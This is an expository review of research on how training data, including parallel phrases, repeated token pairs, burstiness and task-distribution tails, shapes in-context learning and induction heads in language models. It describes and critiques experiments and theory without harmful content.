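The phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, with a median of 292. Chen and colleagues suggest that this distance could explain why models can use the early examples in a long prompt. But two random positions in a 1,024-token window are also about 341 tokens apart on average (a third of the window), with a median of 300, so the distances may reflect the length of the window more than any property of parallel structures.

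The pairs also varied in type. Some were synonyms, some shared a layout, such as a blank line followed by a year, and some required knowledge, such as a basketball player's name followed by the player's position. Chen and colleagues treat each type as a different task that the model practises, and conclude that this diversity is crucial for in-context learning. But their experiment doesn't test that conclusion, because they didn't change how diverse the pairs were while keeping the number of pairs the same.

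### What does the noise teach?

Chen and colleagues would have preferred to train models from scratch, but that was too expensive. They chose random tokens so that the models would "unlearn" what they already knew about parallel structures. They argue that leaving those tokens out of further training would have preserved any existing ability to learn from context.

The model may also learn something new from the noise. Suppose that ordinary text continues a certain pattern 60% of the time and has one particular common word the other 40%. If the researchers replace nine out of ten of the tokens that continue the pattern with random ones, the pattern continues only 6% of the time. The common word still appears 40% of the time, and the other 54% is spread over a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, so the common word is now the best prediction. A model trained on this text learns that patterns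 usually break off, which is different from never having learned to follow them.

The experiment is therefore good causal evidence that training on broken patterns makes a model worse at learning from context. It's weaker evidence about where the ability came from, because such training could damage an ability that the model learned from something else.

The results for other long-range dependencies count against the broadest version of this objection. If the noise had taught models to rely less on earlier text in general, replacing tokens that depend on distant text should have done similar damage, but it did very little damage to the two largest models. So the noise must have taught the models something more specific to parallel phrases.

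### Small models trained on artificial sequences

Wibisono and Wang avoided the problem by training small models from scratch on artificial data. In one corpus, some sentences mentioned a country and its capital in any position, while others gave a country's three-letter Olympic code directly after its name. The prompts alternated countries with either their capitals or their codes. After five examples, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) gave the right code 99% of the time but the right capital only 7% of the time. The model probably did better on codes because only they consistently followed the country names in training as they did in the prompts.

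This fits Chen and colleagues' hypothesis, but an older, simpler kind of model got 65% of the capitals and 79% of the codes right in the same test. It predicts a word from the words around it and ignores their order, so it can't use parallel structure. Wibisono and Wang prove that, under idealised conditions, such a model can complete word pairs just by learning which words occur together. The prompt contains the country's name, and the capital is the word most closely associated with it.

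Something similar may happen in larger models. Wibisono and Wang gave Llama 2 six countries with their capitals, then asked for the capital of another country. It was right 96% of the time when the capital was the country's largest city and 58% of the time when it was not. Large cities tend to appear more often in text, so the gap could be another effect of frequency, although the test didn't measure how often each city appears. Some of what looks like learning from examples may therefore be recall of a common association.

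Association can't help with abstract patterns among unfamiliar combinations. In another experiment, the training sequences had the form *abacdc*, where each letter stands for a token and each group of three ends with the token it began with. The best small transformers completed this pattern perfectly for combinations they had not seen. They still did so when the researchers added three stray tokens to each training sequence without breaking up the groups. When the researchers instead added one stray token at a random place, which could be inside a group, accuracy fell to zero.

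Wibisono and Wang relate this result to Chen and colleagues' finding, since in both cases models need intact patterns. However, the experiment's design partly explains the failure. Each training sequence had exactly one stray token, never in the last position, while the test prompts had none. After five tokens without a stray one, a well-trained model should predict a stray token next, which is wrong on the test.

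Models may also learn one pattern without learning to follow patterns in general. Models trained only on sequences like *aba cdc efe* never gave the natural continuation, *f*, when given the prompt *abb cdd ef*. An ideal model trained on this data would provably answer *e*, however many examples it was given. In a separate experiment, the training data had two patterns, one that repeated the first token of each group and one that repeated the second. A five-layer transformer learned to tell from the prompt which pattern to continue, with about 97% accuracy. This supports the claim that variety matters, though only for very simple patterns.

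### Training larger models with less repetition

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models with 1 billion weights from scratch on the Pile. They excluded a token from the training loss if it completed a two-token sequence that had already appeared in the context window. This rule applied to 31.7% of tokens. The resulting model was much worse than an ordinary model at repeating random sequences. But on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming capitals, it scored 19.5% with five examples, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

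A stricter version also excluded sequences of similar tokens, which would probably include "in 2013" after "in 2015". This removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss. The model scored lower on the standard test, but when the answer was absent from the examples, it beat the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 tasks with a significant difference.

These results suggest that models can learn some tasks from examples without much direct practice at continuing repeated or nearly repeated phrases. They don't contradict Chen and colleagues' experiment, where copying was among the tasks that suffered most. They also don't test parallel structures in general, because the training loss still included phrases that shared a template but used quite different words.

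Excluding tokens could also teach the model to avoid repetition, because it still trained on cases where a repeated phrase broke off but not on those where the phrase continued. Its accuracy at repeating natural text did fall as training went on. The objection to Chen and colleagues' noise therefore applies here too, though a bias against repetition makes the models' success on the other tasks more impressive.

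Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied the period when models first learn to use context. They used influence scores to find the training examples that most helped induction heads form in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. These examples were highly repetitive and included a lot of XML, LaTeX and computer code. Retraining the models without the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, made induction heads form later and weakened the models' use of long contexts. Removing the same number of random examples had almost no effect.

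These researchers intervened while the ability was forming, so they didn't have to make a finished model unlearn anything. But the induction heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential examples, so repetitive text seems to have affected how soon the heads formed more than whether they formed. The study also measured use of context by how much better a model predicts later tokens than early ones, which is not the same as learning a new task from examples.

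### Adding structure to the training data

If certain structures produce in-context learning, adding more of them should strengthen it, but experiments that do this have had mixed results. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) reports that exact copies of tokens in training sequences made in-context learning easier to acquire, even for images and recordings of brain activity. But *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) found that in language models with up to 1 billion weights, adding copied sequences of random tokens made induction heads more active without reliably improving accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt.

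Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tried a natural structure that looks more like a task: passages that define a term and later use it. They trained SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on a billion more tokens that included such passages. They then tested it with prompts that gave invented word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many". Each prompt showed three of the four combinations and asked for the fourth. If "big" is *-or*, "many" is *-nak* and "one" is *-um*, the form of "wug" for "big, many" should be "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the closest example, "big, one", will answer "wug-or-um".

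The natural passages did not change how the model used the prompt. It still relied on the closest example, as it did after more training on ordinary text. Synthetic documents that defined endings and then asked for them did teach the model to produce the missing form, but they were much closer to the test. So a passage can have a structure that seems useful to a person without giving a model enough practice at using it. The experiment added only definitions, rather than parallel phrases in general, and it tested a harder skill than most of Chen and colleagues' tasks did.

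### Learning from context in DNA

If in-context learning required parallel phrases in human language, models trained on other kinds of data shouldn't be able to do it. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* with Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next letter (A, C, G or T) in DNA sequences.

The researchers wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, such as by reversing it or flipping some of its bits. They wrote the bits as randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo2 and as randomly chosen digits for the Qwen3 language models. Each prompt showed several strings before and after a rule was applied, followed by a new string. For both model families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples.

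Evo2 did best at copying and small local changes, while Qwen3 did better when the answer depended on a single bit or on a property of the whole string, such as whether it had more ones than zeros. With only one example, Evo2 did far worse than it would have by always giving the most common output.

Breslow and colleagues conclude that in-context learning can arise from large-scale prediction of any data with enough patterns. Their result is strong evidence that human language isn't necessary, but it doesn't rule out parallel structures as a cause, because genomes also contain many repeated sequences and recurring motifs. Nobody removed these repeats and motifs from Evo2's genomic training data to see whether in-context learning would disappear.

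## Which other properties of text lead models to learn from context?

In experiments, several features of text besides parallel phrases have taught models to learn from context: repeated word pairs, items that come in clusters, large numbers of rare items and differences between documents. Most of the evidence comes from small models or artificial data. Much of it concerns induction heads, and researchers disagree about how much these contribute to learning a task from examples.

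### How an induction head works

An induction head makes B more probable as the next token after a sequence A B … A, where each letter stands for a token.

This takes two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Okafor", and "Mrs" appears again a page later. At "Okafor", a head in an earlier layer records that the previous token was "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head finds the position with this record and raises the probability of the token there, "Okafor". The second step needs the result of the first, so induction heads form in models with two layers but not in models with one.

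The rule works whatever A and B are, so researchers can test whether a head follows it by using a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowing English doesn't help. The head's prefix-matching score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of its attention that goes to the token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that induction heads underlie in-context learning. They followed 34 models through training. Early on, every model with more than one layer went through a short phase in which induction heads formed and the model suddenly became much better at using earlier text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the benefit of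 earlier text.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might also account for most in-context learning in large models, but they described their evidence for this as mainly correlational. To explain how copying could support anything more complex, they argued that some heads match tokens that are similar rather than identical. If A* resembles A and B* resembles B, such a head can use an earlier A* B* to predict B after A.

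One measure of in-context learning is the model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th. If the average loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means that the extra text improves the model's predictions more. A model can improve its score just by repeating the names of a story's characters.

### Do induction heads learn tasks from examples?

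In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found evidence that another kind of head matters more for learning tasks from context. These heads produce a "function vector", a list of numbers that represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model do the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

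To find the heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If this makes the right answer much more probable, the head carries information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Disabling induction heads lowered accuracy, but partly because heads that score high as induction heads also tend to score fairly high as function vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads when they spared the strongest 2% of function vector heads. Disabling function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when they spared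 the strongest induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues, however, had measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Disabling induction heads affected this difference more than disabling function vector heads did in all but the smallest models, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from researchers using "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

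Induction heads could still be a step towards function vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had worked as induction heads earlier in training, and no heads changed in the other direction. Accuracy on tasks also began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps models learn the more complex one.

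An experiment by Şahin and colleagues, which excluded repeated token pairs from the training loss, partly tests this idea. In their ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. In the model trained with this exclusion, only one did, and its score rose gradually. Six of that model's ten highest-scoring heads made the repeated token less probable. Function vector heads still formed, and both models began at about the same point in training to solve tasks whose answers were not in the prompt.

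The model copied poorly because it was trained without repeated pairs, not because it had fewer tokens to learn from. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues instead excluded the same number of tokens at random, the model was correct 93.5% of the time. The model trained without repeated pairs seemed to get worse at in-context learning during training when measured by comparing early and late tokens. However, it did about as well as the ordinary model when the researchers counted only tokens that copying could not predict.

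A sudden wave of induction heads is therefore not necessary for learning tasks from examples. Weak induction heads may still be necessary, because the experiment did not eliminate them. Some appear to need almost no training of their own. The researchers took the output of a layer that records previous tokens in a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. A model may learn to record previous tokens for other reasons, such as joining the pieces of a word, and the random starting weights of some later heads will then make them match repeated sequences slightly.

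The main results also come from one training run per condition, though a comparison at 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

Models may also have more than one way to copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes "concept-level" induction heads, which copy whole words instead of single tokens. These heads handled tasks such as translating words, while token-level heads were essential for copying nonsense. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. This result fits fuzzy copying better than it fits the strict A B … A rule.

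Models seem to form induction heads because copying helps to predict text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion weights and an added component that does the copying. On a test with 128-token sequences, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet they copied random sequences better. Because the added component already did the copying, attention heads that copied would have improved predictions less, so fewer of them formed during training.

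### How much text it takes

Earlier studies put the point at which induction heads form anywhere between 64 million and 3 billion tokens of training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, a study they revised for a 2026 conference, found that two training settings account for most of this range. One is the batch size, B, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update of its weights. The other is the context size, C, the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of training tokens needed is

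N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38, where T = e^13.26, or about 574,000.

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, B^0.63 is about 5.7 and C^0.38 is about 13.9, so N is about 46 million tokens. Each update uses 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so N is about 2,800 updates. The table gives the formula's predictions for this and three other settings. The last row uses the Pythia models' settings.

| Batch size | Context size | Tokens needed | Updates needed |
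|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16 million | 15,600 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 46 million | 2,800 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 407 million | 780 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 820 million | 390 |

With larger batches and longer contexts, models need fewer updates but more tokens before they learn from context. An update based on more text is more useful, but the gain is proportionally smaller than the increase in text. Model size made no detectable difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights.

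Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed numbers of tokens. This correlation somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, which puts B and C on both sides of the comparison. When the researchers predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still a good result.

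Models that formed induction heads after fewer updates did not always reach a lower loss. With 1,024-token contexts and a fixed total of a billion training tokens, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64. Models trained with larger batches formed the heads after fewer updates but received too few updates overall.

### Repeated pairs of words

The formula doesn't include any property of the text. To test how the text matters, Aoyama and colleagues first selected passages from a web corpus, varying the share that contained a repeated pair of tokens from 30% to 100%. More repetition made the induction heads stronger but did not significantly change when they began to form, and none formed at 30%.

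This result may be compatible with Chen, Luo and Pan's seemingly conflicting finding that induction heads formed later when they removed the most influential, highly repetitive examples. If less repetition makes a head's score rise more slowly from the same starting point, the score will also reach any given level later.

For finer control, the researchers defined two properties of repeated pairs. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat the first token of an earlier pair, completing the pattern A B … A. Reliability is the share of those cases in which B comes next. If 100 tokens in a 1,000-token text complete the pattern and B follows in 30 of those cases, the frequency is 0.1 and the reliability is 0.3.

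They trained 60 small models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities. They generated the training text from the probabilities with which one token follows another in real web pages, and adjusted the second half of each sequence to have the chosen frequency and reliability. Whether induction heads formed depended on both, and the highest prefix-matching score in a model closely followed the formula

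score = σ(4.30 × (0.47 log f + 1.25 log r + 2.32)),

where f is frequency, r is reliability and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Reliability has more than twice the weight of frequency. A text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 has exactly as many repeated pairs as one with a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, since 3% of tokens complete one in both. But the formula predicts a score of 0.24 for the first text and 0.01 for the second, and in the experiment only the first produced induction heads.

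By the same formula, a score of 0.5 requires a reliability of about 0.89 if the frequency is 0.01, but only 0.37 if the frequency is 0.1. A model can therefore learn to copy from a rare pattern that almost always holds, but not from a common one that usually fails, presumably because copying would then give the wrong token most of the time.

### Grammar-like structure and word frequencies

Aoyama and colleagues then built nine artificial languages to see what else matters. Each language's word frequencies were uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian. In six of the languages, each word affected which word came next, a property they call local dependency. Three of these six also had word categories, and words in the same category were followed by similar words, much as adjectives in English are often followed by nouns.

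Without local dependency, no induction heads formed, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. The researchers suggest that a model may not learn to use earlier words at all if the current word doesn't help predict the next one. However, other measures showed partial copying in some of these languages, so the result depends on how one defines an induction head.

With local dependency, induction heads always formed when frequency and reliability were both 0.9 and never formed when both were 0.1, regardless of categories or the shape of the word frequencies. Those two properties did matter near the boundary between forming and not forming. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only with the language that had both categories and a Zipfian distribution, which is the most like English of the nine languages.

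All the models in these two experiments had two layers and 50 million weights, and the study did not test whether they could learn tasks from examples. Its results therefore explain which texts lead models to learn to copy. If Yin and Steinhardt are right, copying is only indirectly related to learning tasks.

### Clusters, rare items and changing meanings

The idea that a skewed distribution encourages learning from context is older. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained models on sequences of images and labels, each sequence ending with an unlabelled image. The images showed characters from different writing systems. A model could label the last image by recalling the label from training, which the researchers call in-weights learning, or by finding a similar image earlier in the sequence and using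 its label, which is in-context learning.

Models learned more from context when images of the same character came in clusters, a property called burstiness. Words also cluster in real text. The name "Okafor" may appear forty times in one novel and nowhere in the next thousand documents, so one appearance makes another more likely. Models also learned more from context when the data included many rare characters, presumably because memorising thousands of labels from a few examples each is slow. Changing the labels from one sequence to another had the same effect, since a memorised label would then often be wrong. Names and pronouns similarly refer to different people in different documents.

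Most of these changes made models better at learning from context and worse at recalling labels from training. The exception was a Zipfian distribution, which let one model do both. This is probably because a few items are common enough to be worth memorising, while the model still needs context for the many rare ones. So although models know less about rare words, as the studies of arithmetic and grammar found, those words may also help models learn to use the surrounding text.

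*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced the effects of burstiness, large numbers of classes and skewed frequencies in a minimal network made only of attention layers, so these effects don't depend on a large or complicated model. But both this study and the study it reproduced used labelled items rather than text. Aoyama and colleagues replaced the division of whole sequences into bursty and non-bursty with rates that apply to ordinary next-token prediction.

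### Learning which kind of document this is

A simple calculation shows why a model that only predicts the next token should learn from context. Suppose that B follows A with probability 0.9 in half of all documents and with probability 0.1 in the other half. The rest of the time, C follows A. At the start of a document, nothing yet indicates which kind it is, so the model's best estimate of the probability that B follows A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

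Now A B appears once. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this document is of the first kind becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The next time A appears, the probability that B follows is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If B does follow, the probability rises to 0.89. If C follows instead, the two observations cancel out and the probability returns to 0.5.

The context is useful here only because documents differ in how often B follows A. If B followed A half the time in every document, the pair A B would be just as common in the corpus as a whole, but the best estimate of the probability that B comes after A would stay at 0.5 however often the pair had just appeared. Counts of words or word pairs over the whole corpus would be the same in both cases.

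*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) generalises this reasoning. A model minimises its training loss by matching the true probability of each token given everything before it. If earlier tokens carry information about later ones, the loss of such a model must fall as the context grows. In the example, the average loss on the token after A starts at 1 bit and falls to 0.68 bits after one sighting of A and 0.59 bits after two. It approaches 0.47 bits, the randomness that remains even when the model knows which kind of document it has.

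The same argument explains why induction heads are useful. In one experiment by Riechers and colleagues, half the sequences mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and the other half "Mr. Wonka". Either name could follow the first "Mr." in a sequence, but after that, copying the earlier name was always right. Small transformers trained on these sequences showed the same sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues had linked to induction heads. If every sequence had mentioned Mr. Dursley, the model could have memorised the name instead of learning to copy it.

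Real documents usually differ in more gradual ways. The researchers modeled this with sequences of coin tosses, each made with one coin from a set with different biases. With many different coins, more context could reduce the loss by only about another 1/(2n) nats after n tosses, an amount that halved each time the context doubled. For a fair coin, the loss rose at first, because one or two tosses made a biased coin seem more likely than it was. Misleading early examples in a prompt could have the same effect.

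The theory covers only new sequences of the kinds that occurred in training. A prompt with examples of a task may not resemble any document in the corpus. Xie and colleagues (2022), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had addressed this difficulty earlier. In their account, each document has a hidden "concept", such as its topic and format, and the model has to infer the concept in order to continue the document coherently. With a prompt, it infers the concept that the examples share:

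P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all possible concepts. Three countries with their capitals make "a list of capitals" a far more probable concept than "a list of trading partners", so the model gives another capital. No ordinary document would jump from one unrelated example to the next as a prompt does. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can succeed despite this mismatch, under certain conditions, if the training text is a mixture of hidden Markov models. These are simple text generators that move between unseen states and produce a token at each step.

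They also trained models on a small artificial corpus of this kind. Larger models learned better from context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. The order of the examples mattered, and in some cases models did better with no examples than with a few. All three effects also occur in large language models.

Studies disagree about which networks can learn from context. In the image experiments by Chan, Santoro and colleagues, transformers could, but recurrent networks, an older type that reads text one token at a time, could not. Xie and colleagues found in-context learning in recurrent networks as well, and Riechers and colleagues saw one show the same sudden improvement on the Dursley and Wonka sequences. Riechers and colleagues suggest that the type of network may matter mainly for patterns outside the training data. For instance, an induction head can copy pairs of tokens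 that never occurred together in training.

### Does the model consider only what it has seen?

A Bayesian account also has to specify which possibilities the model considers. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied this with regression, classification and a task in which the model predicted the next ball drawn from an urn. Each urn held a different mixture of ball types. A memorising strategy assumes that the current urn is one of those in the training data. A generalising strategy allows for any mixture and estimates it from the balls drawn so far.

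Transformers trained on a few urns behaved like memorisers, and those trained on many behaved like generalisers. With an intermediate number, models often generalised at first and memorised later in training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising gives better predictions on the training data, but the model has to store every urn, which takes longer to learn when there are more of them. A formula based on this trade-off, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the models' behaviour almost perfectly.

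Variety in the training data matters because a model that sees only a few patterns can do best by recognising which one it is dealing with. It needs a more general method only when there are too many patterns to store.

### Common and rare tasks

How common each pattern is also matters. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, a theoretical study first released in 2025, treat pretraining data as a mixture of tasks in which some are much more common than others. They derive an upper limit on how far an ideal Bayesian model will be from identifying the right task after T observations. Its main term is proportional to

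log(1/π(θ*)) / T,

where π(θ*) is how common the task θ* was in pretraining. For a task that makes up a thousandth of the mixture, log(1/π) is about 6.9. For one that makes up a millionth, it is about 13.8. By this limit, the second task needs about twice as many observations in the prompt, although it is a thousand times rarer.

A distribution of tasks has a heavy tail if unusual tasks are not extremely rare. In the study, a task is often a number, such as the slope that relates one quantity to another. Under a normal distribution, which has a light tail, the limit on how hard a slope is to identify grows with the square of the slope, so a slope of 100 is a hundred times as hard to identify as a slope of 10. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the limit grows with the logarithm of the slope, so the larger slope is only twice as hard to identify. Heavy tails therefore make a model better at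 recognising unusual tasks.

The disadvantage is that a model needs more training tasks to learn a heavy-tailed distribution well. A limited sample will contain a few extreme tasks that have a large effect on the model and miss many others. A second theorem gives an upper limit on the difference between a model's error on its training tasks and its error on new ones. This limit shrinks with more training tasks but is higher when the tail is heavier.

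Azizian and Hasan tested both predictions by training transformers on regression problems. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, models trained on light-tailed distributions did best on typical problems, and those trained on heavy-tailed distributions did best on unusual ones. With few training tasks, the models trained on heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage. Strong dependence between distant parts of a sequence, which is also typical of text, made a shortage of tasks more harmful. On one set of problems with strong dependence, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error, while the same cut made hardly any difference when dependence was weak.

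The trade-off could explain why skewed data helps in-context learning only up to a point in experiments like those of Chan, Santoro and colleagues. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) found a separate way that adding variety can do harm. They derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on regression problems. More varied training tasks lowered the error when the test tasks were similar to them, but could raise it when they were not. Even training on exactly the kind of tasks in the test did not always give the lowest error.

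Azizian and Hasan suggest that text with a long tail of tasks may help language models learn from prompts but make them generalise less well. They tested only numerical problems, where they chose every task themselves. A web corpus doesn't come with a list of the tasks it contains, so testing the idea on language would first require a way to identify and count them.
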